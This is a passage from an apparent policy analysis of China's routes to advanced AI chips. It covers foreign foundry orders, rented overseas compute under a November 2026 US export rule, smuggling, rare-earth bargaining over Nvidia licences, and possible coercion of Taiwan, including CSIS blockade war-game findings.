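A Chinese company can also design its own chip and pay TSMC or Samsung to make it. One illegal order of this kind, which Huawei placed with TSMC through Sophgo, may have yielded more computing power than all the smuggling. If Huawei used every processor from that order in working Ascend 910Cs, they would provide up to 1.1 million H100-equivalents at ChinaTalk's conversion rate.

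The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened its checks on foundries in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS began to presume that processors made on 16 nm, 14 nm or finer processes were restricted AI chips unless someone could show otherwise, which TSMC could do by checking a design's computing power and other features. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7 nm process until 19 November 2026, but Reuters couldn't verify the arrangements.

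The November rule removed that option for Chinese designers. Their chips now need an American licence unless BIS has approved the designer, and its approved list includes no mainland Chinese company. TSMC has halted the affected orders at 16 nm and below, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*. It will generally offer these customers only 28 nm and 40 nm processes, without HBM or advanced packaging, which rules out competitive AI chips. The Financial Times reported that Samsung has also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers.

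The restrictions also affect companies outside China. Designers based in Israel, for instance, can't qualify for the new "authorized" status and need individual approval from BIS, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

No public figures show how many AI chips Chinese companies were legally getting from TSMC. The chip designers that lose access to TSMC will now compete with Huawei for SMIC's capacity.

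### Renting chips abroad

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of American AI chips as BIS tightened its controls on China. Much of the demand came from data centres serving Chinese customers, according to National Law Review (2026).

ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.03 million H100-equivalents has a 90% range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk added up known projects, such as ByteDance's cluster with the American cloud company Oracle in Johor, Malaysia, and then made an allowance for undiscovered rentals. The Johor cluster is the biggest source of uncertainty. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

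ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel to and from China. A reader's comment on the article disputes this, probably correctly. The chips in a training run have to exchange data with one another very quickly, but they are all in the same building, and an extra fraction of a second makes little difference to an engineer starting the run from Beijing. Distance does matter if a company's rented chips are scattered across many sites, because the company can't easily use them together in one run. The reader thinks China's own restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle than the delay.

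Renting became important partly because BIS has required licences since November 2023 for chip sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026, after the rollback of another rule had created doubt about it, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the question was whether Chinese AI companies operating in countries such as Malaysia had been able to acquire high-end processors.

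### The rule of 19 November 2026

The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The limit also covers companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and companies from Macau and 21 other countries under American arms embargoes.

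A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12 million with 758 H100s, or with 223 of the newer B300s.

This is very little computing power for a large AI developer. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 757 H100s more than ten years. The limit also covers separate sites that work as a single pool. Chinese companies would need about 1,350 unconnected data centres, each just below the limit, to replace all the computing power ChinaTalk thinks they rent. Those might be enough to run finished models, but not to train large ones.

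Chip sellers have to find out who their customers' customers are and who owns them. If a data centre's operator won't disclose this, BIS presumes the seller knows that the data centre serves Chinese companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the limit also covers a customer in a third country that rents chips to train models for a Chinese company. Computing used only to recommend products or content is exempt, as long as the supplier files a report. ByteDance could presumably still rent chips to choose videos for TikTok's users, but not to generate videos.

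Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to a second summary in National Law Review (2026). That period ends on 17 February 2027, so the rule's effect on existing rentals won't be clear before then. BIS will judge applications case by case.

To curb smuggling, a separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports its shipments monthly. Oracle could therefore still bring chips into Malaysia without this licence, but it would need a licence to provide ByteDance with more than 12 million TPP. Another licence requirement covers the United Arab Emirates, with exemptions for approved companies and a presumption that BIS will approve other applications.

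Washington may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

The rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country isn't an export. Chinese companies can still rent American chips there. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that CBS News found some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced Nvidia chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia.

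BIS also says that some rentals were illegal all along. Since 2023 it has required a licence to export AI chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. It now reads those words to include supplying chips to a data centre that provides more than half of its computing power to a Chinese company, and it advises anyone who has done so to come forward.

This is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice that its regulations didn't cover computing as a service. As WilmerHale points out, BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. A data centre company that challenged the rule in court would have a reasonable argument. The government may also be divided. BIS took the unusual step of stating in its *News and Updates* that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed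 and written the rule.

### Does leakage make the controls pointless?

ChinaTalk says that remote access made the controls on leading chips "impotent". Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further in May 2025 and called export controls a failure, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He complained mainly that the controls had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95% to 50% and hadn't stopped China from developing its own chips. Huang had an obvious interest in the question, since Nvidia had just written off billions of dollars of H20 chips.

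Others argue that controls work even when some chips get through. CNAS (2023) argued that efforts to curb smuggling would make large-scale training more expensive for China. It expected that people could smuggle thousands or tens of thousands of chips a year if they tried. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is several times higher, at 280,000 chips.

Higher prices don't seem to deter buyers much. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even at double the price, a B300 would offer about three times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT at its recent price. If the controls on physical chips work, they work mainly by limiting how many chips buyers can get.

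The other measures of access differ a great deal between the three routes:

| | Quantity (H100-equivalents) | Quality | Speed | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | About 480,000 in 2025 | Nvidia's best, but without servicing | Months after release | Chips stay in China, but networks get caught |
| Chinese designs made abroad | Up to 1.1 million from Huawei's order; legal orders unknown | Below Nvidia's best | Slowed by design and manufacturing | Mostly closed since November 2026 |
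| Rented chips | About 1.03 million in use | Nvidia's best, with servicing | Immediate once a data centre has room | Lasts only while the provider may supply them |

The two views also imply different outcomes from a full cutoff. If leakage makes controls pointless, smuggling should expand to replace whatever China loses, but if controls limit how many chips get through, smuggling should grow for a while and still fall far short of replacing the loss.

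The H20 ban of April 2025 was a small test of whether smuggling could replace legal sales. China had been buying about 45,000 H100-equivalents of H20s per quarter, assuming it spread its purchases over five quarters. Between April and July, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. The smuggled chips nearly matched the lost sales in processing power, but there were only about 24,000 of them in place of 300,000 H20s, so they had far less total memory for running models. Some of them would also have been smuggled in without the ban.

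A full cutoff would leave a much larger gap. To match even a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, China would need 2.3 million H100-equivalents a year, about sixteen times the computing power of all the servers in the Super Micro case. Smuggling at the 2025 rate would provide a fifth of that, or a little over half at the top of Epoch AI's range. The number of chips needed would also keep rising, and smugglers would have to hide ever larger orders from American investigators and, before long, Taiwanese ones. There does seem to be a limit on how many chips smuggling can supply, then, but it depends on enforcement. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as its duties grew.

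Smuggling would still matter in a full cutoff, and smuggling Nvidia chips could become China's main way to get new chips suited to training advanced models. The median estimate of the amount smuggled in 2025 is more than half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and Huawei's output depends partly on foreign memory that is running out.

ChinaTalk's criticism was largely right about renting, at least until November 2026. Restricting shipments did little good while Chinese companies could use the same chips over a network. But renting is the easiest route to close, because a provider can end a customer's access without moving any chips. If a full cutoff included computing rented in the United States and abroad, China would lose more than a third of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count almost at once, though the smuggled chips would keep running.

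## Bargaining for licences with rare earths and market access

China can also bargain with the United States to resume chip sales. It can threaten to withhold something American industry needs, such as rare earths, or offer something Washington wants, such as large orders for farm goods. A deal would bring in good chips quickly, but only for as long as Washington kept issuing licences.

### What China can withhold

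Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in powerful permanent magnets for car motors, wind turbines and missile guidance. China mines about 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, refines more than 90% and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. New mines elsewhere do little to reduce dependence on China while their ore still has to be refined there.

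Bank of America values the whole rare-earth market at only about $6 billion, according to Freedom Bunker's *Pentagon Quietly Tells Contractors Chinese Minerals Are Still Welcome* (2026). The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the controls China announced in 2025 would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, though not all of it would be lost, since factories would draw on stocks and find some substitutes. China would therefore give up less than $1 of sales for every $1,000 of foreign production it threatened. Carmakers have the most at risk, over $3 trillion, and defence and data centres are also exposed, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

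China also controls exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. It controls exports of graphite too, and processes more than 90% of the world's supply.

China can bargain by offering or withholding access to its market. It can buy more soybeans or let its companies import more Nvidia chips. It can also punish foreign firms. In June 2026 it put ten American companies on its export control list, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

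### How the licensing system works

In December 2024, soon after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

Licensing is more flexible than a ban. Officials can approve enough magnets to keep a friendly country's car factories open, delay an arms supplier's application, and change the pace of approvals without announcing it. The April controls forced some carmakers outside China to cut or temporarily stop production, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*.

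In October 2025 Beijing announced that it would extend its export controls to goods made in other countries if they contained Chinese rare earths or were made using Chinese rare-earth technology. A factory in Germany could need Chinese permission to ship a motor to Ohio. Washington had used much the same method against Huawei in 2020. Beijing also restricted exports of equipment for processing rare earths, and the IEA warned that this could slow the construction of rival refineries and magnet plants.

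China suspended the October rules before enforcing them, so its officials' ability to trace a few grams of metal through foreign factories is untested. The April controls did not require such tracing, because customs officers could stop the magnets at Chinese ports.

### From the H20 ban to the Shenzhen summit

The bargaining over chips began in April 2025, when the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. American negotiators thought they had secured more rare earths at talks in Geneva in May. Before the next round, in London in June, Washington restricted other exports, including chip design software. It then lifted those restrictions in return for more rare earths, according to *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025).

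Trump's team insisted throughout that the H20 was not up for discussion. In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to license it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had earlier denied any trade of chips for rare earths, called the H20 restrictions "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

The next round of bargaining went faster. On 29 September 2025 Washington issued the Affiliate Rule, which extended its export blacklists to companies at least half owned by firms already on them. China announced its wider rare-earth controls ten days later. At the end of October, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States paused the Affiliate Rule and capped its new tariffs at about 20%, while China suspended the October controls and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for a year. But China kept its general licensing requirements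 and its ban on exports for American military use, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund points out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and on 15 January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Exports could not reduce the supply available to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to those customers. Independent testers in the United States had to check the chips, and because the chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, the US government charged a 25% tariff when they arrived for testing.

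The summit in Beijing in May 2026 left the chip dispute unsettled. The two governments agreed to set up a Board of Trade, and the White House said China would buy $17 billion of American farm goods a year. At a summit in Washington in September, they extended the trade truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Washington had considered an extension of three to six months and Beijing had wanted a longer one, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир'я до 2027 року*.

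The truce did not lapse in November 2026. China formally extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls (Fitzgerald 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*), and later that month extended its suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January. Between those announcements, Washington issued its rule on rented chips and foreign foundries. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

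Both sides have since added pressure. Washington announced plans for 20% tariffs on Chinese goods and warned that it could double them if talks collapse. China imposed export controls on some advanced robots and their parts, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

### Licences for 879,868 chips

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licence records that the government normally keeps confidential. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD had asked to ship 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868 chips in 21 applications.

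BIS approved all 150,000 chips Tencent had asked for, but 75,000 of the about 950,000 Alibaba had requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. It cleared ByteDance and a subsidiary for a combined total of about 150,000 Nvidia and AMD chips.

If each chip is roughly equivalent to one H100, the approved chips match the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. The full 3.4 million chips would have more than doubled the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to China.

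Very few of the chips arrived in the months covered by the records. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May but Nvidia had delivered none, and that in July the BIS head, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* notes that the records mark orders for ByteDance, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi as "not shipped".

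Deliveries picked up later in the year. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of H200s and other Hopper-generation chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

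The estimate of 600,000 stored chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The $2.4 billion in those accounts would work out to $4,000 per chip, while dealers in mainland China were asking about $110,000 per chip for complete H200 servers. Including the previous quarter's smaller sales would still leave the average far below that price. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the stored chips as licensed sales, or the estimate is too high.

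Given the late start, most of the 678,000 Nvidia AI chips that IDC counted as shipped in China in the first half of 2026 must have been something other than licensed H200s, such as weaker models or smuggled chips. Demand for the weaker models is strong. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export controls, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

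On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Kress didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain Nvidia's halt, since it makes little sense to send more chips to a full warehouse. But the timing also suggests a political motive. Nvidia announced a board panel on national security and export compliance the same day, and an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. Both motives may have played a part. Beijing could lift its import limits tomorrow, but it can't do much about Nvidia's trouble in Congress.

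### Why Beijing kept the chips out

Chinese officials seem to worry most about becoming dependent on American technology again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that selling China Nvidia's "fourth-best" product would keep the country reliant on American technology. Senior officials, including Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, found this insulting, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by 聯合新聞網. Regulators privately asked companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, and Ding warned big AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor.

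The worry also had a practical basis. Washington had already ended three rounds of legal Nvidia sales, and a company that rebuilt its systems around the H200 would risk losing its supply in the same way.

Beijing also wants to guarantee customers for Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. In July 2026 The Information reported that officials would let companies buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but wanted them to prefer Chinese chips for running models. This division makes sense because Chinese chips have a much better record at running models than at training them.

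However, a near-total block makes little sense in 2026 as a way to protect Huawei's sales. Huawei can't fill the orders it has, so most imported H200s would add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. A better argument for the block is that developers who can get Nvidia chips will keep writing for Nvidia's tools, and Huawei needs those developers to find and fix the faults in its own tools.

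In public, officials gave a different reason, questioning whether Nvidia's products were secure. The American licence terms probably added to those doubts, since they send each H200 through a laboratory in the United States before it goes to China. But security looks more like a supporting reason than the main one, because officials who believed the chips were compromised would hardly let the country's leading AI companies train models on them.

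The policy raises chip prices in China and limits its computing power. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. If the 600,000 stored H200s exist, letting them in would increase China's computing power by about a fifth.

### Did rare earths buy the licences?

The case that China's control of rare earths led to American concessions is strong for some of them but weak for H200 exports, the concession that could have added the most computing power.

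| American concession | Age of the restriction | Evidence that rare earths caused it | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software, summer 2025 | Weeks | A direct exchange after the London talks | Few |
| H20, July 2025 | Three months | Bessent's later statement | Nvidia's lobbying |
| Pause of the Affiliate Rule, autumn 2025 | About a month | China's controls came ten days after the rule, and the pause was part of the truce | Few |
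| H200, December 2025 | Years | It followed the Busan summit | Lobbying, and the wish to keep China dependent |

Treasury Secretary Bessent's statement about the H20 is useful evidence, but he made it after the decision, when he had good reason to present the reversal as a clever trade. Huang had also met Trump the week before Nvidia's announcement.

The H200 decision followed trade talks, and Reuters describes it as part of a licensing agreement that the two governments negotiated. But Beijing then kept most of the chips out, which is odd for a government that had used its best leverage to get them. It may have wanted the precedent more than the chips, or changed its mind once Lutnick's reasoning became public. A simpler explanation is that the H200 was never a high priority. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry was still asking for tariff cuts in return for more farm purchases, according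 to The Jakarta Post's *US urges China to meet rare earths commitments ahead of Trump-Xi meetings* (2026).

Nvidia wanted the sales, and Huang lobbied for months before the January rule. Freedom Bunker reports that while officials were writing the rule's terms, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, described a meeting with Trump and Huang to more than a dozen of them, then said, "He wants this to go fast".

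In 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Trump lightens chip bans on China* reported Huang's argument that the United States should want the world to build on American technology, just as it wants the world to use the dollar. Kessler defended the January rule similarly, saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". If Washington followed this reasoning, it would sell China older chips and withhold the newest, which is what it did. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's current Rubin chips. Blackwell, the generation in between, is also still banned, though Trump suggested in November that China might get it in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

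Lobbying and the dependence argument therefore explain the H200 licences better than rare earths do. Rare earths may still have helped by weakening the officials who would have objected, and there is some evidence that the US held back on new export controls. In July 2026 Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese companies to an export control list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that Trump had turned export controls into "a bargaining chip".

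The November 2026 rule shows the limits of that restraint, because Washington closed off most large-scale renting while it still needed Chinese rare earths and wanted to extend the truce. The rule came four days after Huang resigned, which fits the view that Nvidia's influence had been holding back tighter controls. It isn't a full test of China's leverage, though, because Beijing threatened countermeasures but took none against the rule. Goldman Sachs economists think Beijing saw the rule as manageable and even convenient, since it pushes Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

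So far, bargaining with rare earths has worked best against controls that were only weeks or months old, before companies and officials had adjusted to them. It hasn't restored China's access to EUV machines, advanced HBM or Nvidia's best chips.

### Would the leverage survive a full cutoff?

China would still have its minerals after a full chip cutoff, and it would have fewer reasons not to withhold them. Halting rare earth exports now would end the truce and invite new American controls. After a full cutoff, the US would have few controls left to add, although it could still raise tariffs or impose financial sanctions.

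China could also pressure each ally separately. A full cutoff needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as well as the United States, so China could offer magnets to the first government that resumed servicing or sales. German carmakers, for instance, might press Berlin over the optics and lasers that ASML buys from German companies.

The pressure on the United States would be severe at first. From 1 January 2027, an executive order sharply limits the Pentagon's power to exempt contractors from a ban on Chinese rare earths, magnets and tungsten. But according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker, Pentagon officials have told major contractors that they can still get waivers in urgent cases, because suppliers say they can't deliver enough missiles, ammunition and engines without Chinese material. Tripp Hornick, a supply-chain adviser to four administrations, said that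 rebuilding depleted stockpiles without China was "currently impossible".

China's threats would work best before either side had acted. Governments willing to order a full cutoff would probably have expected a mineral embargo and decided to bear it. China would then have to cause enough damage to change their minds, while its own exporters lost sales and its fabs ran down their spare parts. Foreign companies would also have less to fear from losing the Chinese market, because they would already have lost much of it to the cutoff. They could still lobby to get it back, as Nvidia did in 2025.

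Even if the White House wanted a deal, it might not be able to deliver one. Trump could reopen H20 and H200 sales because BIS writes the licensing rules. The MATCH Act would put export limits on chipmaking machines into law, leaving the White House much less room to trade those limits away. Goldman's economists think that if the act is passed and strictly enforced, China could restrict rare earth exports again and use its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law against toolmakers. That would come closer than anything so far to testing this leverage under a full cutoff.

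Even if a bargain succeeded, it might end only part of the cutoff. Spare parts and servicing for ASML's machines would be worth more to China than another batch of H200s, because they would keep its own chip production going. They would also be easy to cut off again.

### How soon other suppliers will weaken it

Wu Xinbo, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, was relaxed about the two-month extension of the truce in September. Wu said the Americans could not end their reliance on Chinese rare earths in two months and would be back to ask for more magnets. Wu is plainly right about a period that short.

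Over ten years, other countries could reduce their dependence on China more in refining than in magnets. China's share of rare-earth refining fell from 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, after new projects opened in the United States and Malaysia. It could reach 70% by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule, according to Hiru News' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA*. Freedom Bunker cites IEA estimates that the magnet plants companies have announced outside China would meet well below 20% of demand there in 2035. Trump's statement in November that the United States would match China's rare-earth production within ten months is not a serious forecast.

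The main obstacle to building rare-earth supply outside China is that investors need to know someone will buy the more expensive metal once China's exports resume. Samarium, which goes into heat-resistant magnets for missiles, has cost 346 times as much in North America as in China. Shares in two American rare-earth companies fell by as much as 9% and 10% on news of the Pentagon's waivers, because waivers mean fewer guaranteed customers. Money is a smaller obstacle, since the IEA estimates that about $60 billion over a decade could build enough supply to meet demand for magnet rare earths outside China by 2035, which is very little compared with the production at risk.

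China's leverage over weapons makers should fade sooner than its leverage over carmakers, because governments can reserve the first non-Chinese magnets for defence and pay almost any price for them. Beijing can slow this loss of leverage by selling just enough rare earths to keep new mines and refineries unprofitable. In October 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that rare earths were arriving, but not at the agreed volume or pace, according to Mint's *'Fully and immediately': US urges China to honour trade commitments*. He blamed part of the shortfall on bureaucracy in some Chinese departments.

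On these forecasts, China will keep much of its control over the supply of magnets until at least the mid-2030s, when the AI Futures Project expects it to be making 7 nm chips in quantity on its own lithography machines. Its own EUV machines will probably take longer, so China could lose its best bargaining tool while it still needs foreign machines for the most advanced chips.

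## Pressing Taiwan for chips without invading it

China can also press Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, without invading. Chinese companies can hire TSMC's engineers and take its trade secrets. Beijing can impose a quarantine, in which its coast guard decides which ships may reach the island, or a blockade, in which its armed forces stop most traffic. It can also use threats to get a political settlement that leaves the factories working under Chinese influence. Of these options, only a settlement could bring China large numbers of TSMC's chips, and Taipei couldn't deliver one on its own.

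### Hiring engineers and taking secrets

Chinese chip companies often recruit in Taiwan illegally. Taiwanese law requires them to get approval before they operate there, and some avoid this by posing as Taiwanese or foreign firms. Since 2020 Taiwan's investigation bureau has pursued 166 cases of suspected hidden Chinese ownership, with 36 convictions, according to TechRadar's *Taiwan is cracking down on tech companies hiding their illegal Chinese ownership*. SMIC is among the companies under suspicion. Recruiters have reportedly offered up to ten times the usual pay. In July and August 2026, 330 agents searched 64 sites and questioned 114 people about 17 Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*.

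In July prosecutors also charged a former TSMC deputy director with copying 21 trade secrets for use in China. *Taiwán investiga 17 empresas financiadas por el régimen chino* (Infobae, 2026) reports that they accuse the defendant of studying the material at home and conspiring to set up a company in China to analyse semiconductor materials and hire Taiwanese engineers. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reports that prosecutors indicted four former employees. In April a court imposed sentences of up to ten years for stealing TSMC secrets and fined the local unit of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker.

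Experienced engineers could help SMIC most with yield, since halving its defects could roughly double the number of large AI chips it gets from each wafer. SMIC would keep that knowledge even in a full cutoff. But the engineers can't bring EUV machines with them, and much of what they know about TSMC's most advanced processes depends on those machines. Hiring them also wouldn't relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC doesn't make.

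### A customs quarantine

CSIS defines a quarantine as an operation led by law enforcement to control sea or air traffic, and a blockade as a military campaign to cut that traffic sharply. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that a blockade, unlike a quarantine, is an act of war. Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it could describe even a heavily armed operation as domestic policing.

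In CSIS's scenarios, Beijing announces "enhanced customs inspection rules" that take effect 48 hours later. Cargo ships and tankers bound for Taiwan must file declarations with Chinese authorities. The coast guard boards ships that don't comply, and officials threaten their owners with fines or the loss of Chinese business. The smaller operation covers one main port and winds down after about a week if most companies obey. The larger one lasts more than two weeks. In both, some Chinese ships stay behind.

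China has practised parts of this. In February 2024 it began patrolling more regularly around Kinmen, a Taiwanese island close to the mainland. That May, Chinese official media said the same inspections could extend to "even the entire Taiwan Strait", according to CSIS's *Responding to a More Coercive Chinese Coast Guard*. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says China harassing shipping with east coast patrol* (2026) reports that since June 2026 the Chinese coast guard has also patrolled off Taiwan's east coast, where allied supplies would arrive in a war. In early November more than 100 Chinese ships joined unannounced drills around Taiwan and in the western Pacific, according to a Taiwanese security official quoted in Babel's *Reuters*.

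China might have to stop very few ships. When insurers withdrew war-risk cover in the Persian Gulf in 2026, tanker traffic fell from 138 transits to fewer than eight within days, according to CIMSEC's *Asia-Pacific*.

A quarantine is better suited than a blockade to getting chips, because inspectors could let gas, chemicals and machine parts through to TSMC while holding up other cargo. CSIS doubts that a quarantine could hurt Taiwan enough to make it surrender, but Beijing could ask for something smaller, such as renewed sales of advanced chips. However, TSMC stopped those sales because of American rules. To resume them, it would have to break those rules and risk losing the American technology it depends on.

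### How a blockade would stop the fabs

Taiwan imports about 98% of its energy. Natural gas generates almost half of its electricity and coal another 30%, according to *Chinese Coercion of Taiwan's Energy Lifelines* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank. The gas arrives by ship as a very cold liquid, and Taiwan has few tanks that can hold it. In July 2026 Taiwan had enough gas for at least 11 days, according to TVBS's *紐時示警中共「準封鎖」！台灣天然氣僅撐11天 賴總統急兵推* (2026).

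Cancian (2025), in *Lights Out?*, a CSIS study based on 26 war games, estimates how long each fuel would last. Combined with FDD's figure for the loss of gas and the electricity levels given at CSIS's launch event, the estimates look like this:

| Time after imports stop | Fuel that runs out | Electricity left |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 days | Natural gas | About half |
| 7 to 9 weeks | Coal | About 20% |
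| 20 to 26 weeks | Oil | About 16% |

These times assume that the stocks survive. In *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, CSIS expects China to bombard them in the most likely blockade scenarios. Other estimates of how long Taiwan could last vary. Domino Theory quotes a legislator's adviser who says it could last less than a month, and cites an expert who told an Australian institute that Taiwan's reserves would last at least 40 days.

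The chip factories would probably shut down long before the hospitals. *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (Defense News, 2025) reports that all manufacturing stops when electricity falls to 20% of its normal level. Before that, Taipei would have to choose between supplying homes and industry once natural gas ran out. In an FDD exercise, the Taiwanese players expected energy companies to be preparing to shut down export industries by the seventh day.

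Fabs also need wafers, photoresist and other chemicals, many of them from Japan. CSIS's model focuses mainly on energy, so it could miss shutdowns at fabs that have power but have run out of an essential chemical. Even after restarting, TSMC would need about three months to finish new chips if the shutdown had ruined the wafers in progress.

### What the war games found

CSIS set its games in 2028 and ran each for up to 20 simulated weeks. China had four possible levels of force, from boarding merchant ships to attacking Taiwan, American forces and Japan. The other side also had four, from Taiwanese forces staying near their own coast to American strikes on the Chinese mainland. CSIS fixed both sides' levels in advance in 21 games and let the players escalate or negotiate in five. For each week, it worked out which merchant ships were available, how many got through, and how their cargo affected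 Taiwan's economy and electricity supply.

| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese coast guard and militia board ships; Taiwan responds with force, alone | Taiwan can defeat the operation |
| Chinese submarines and mines; Taiwan fights alone | 40% of inbound ships lost |
| Chinese attacks at sea; the US escorts convoys | Electricity falls to 35%, then recovers fully; more than 100 merchant ships lost |
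| Attacks on Taiwan's grid and US bases; the US spares bases on the mainland | Electricity meets 24% of demand; the US and Taiwan lose 33 warships and 153 merchant ships |

If each voyage carried a 40% risk of loss, only about one ship in five would survive three trips. Cancian concludes that once China used military force, Washington would have to fight or accept Taiwan's capitulation. An airlift wouldn't be enough, since delivering bare necessities would take more than 800 planes a day, according to Taiwan News. With American help, convoys usually kept Taiwan supplied, though often with heavy losses.

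A blockade was dangerous for China too. Naval forces exchanged fire in all five of the games without fixed limits, and two of them ended with American missiles hitting the mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan. Cancian also cites an estimate by the Rhodium Group, a research firm, that a blockade without lethal force would cause worldwide losses of $2 trillion in a year, and a Bloomberg estimate of $5 trillion if the United States responded with sanctions.

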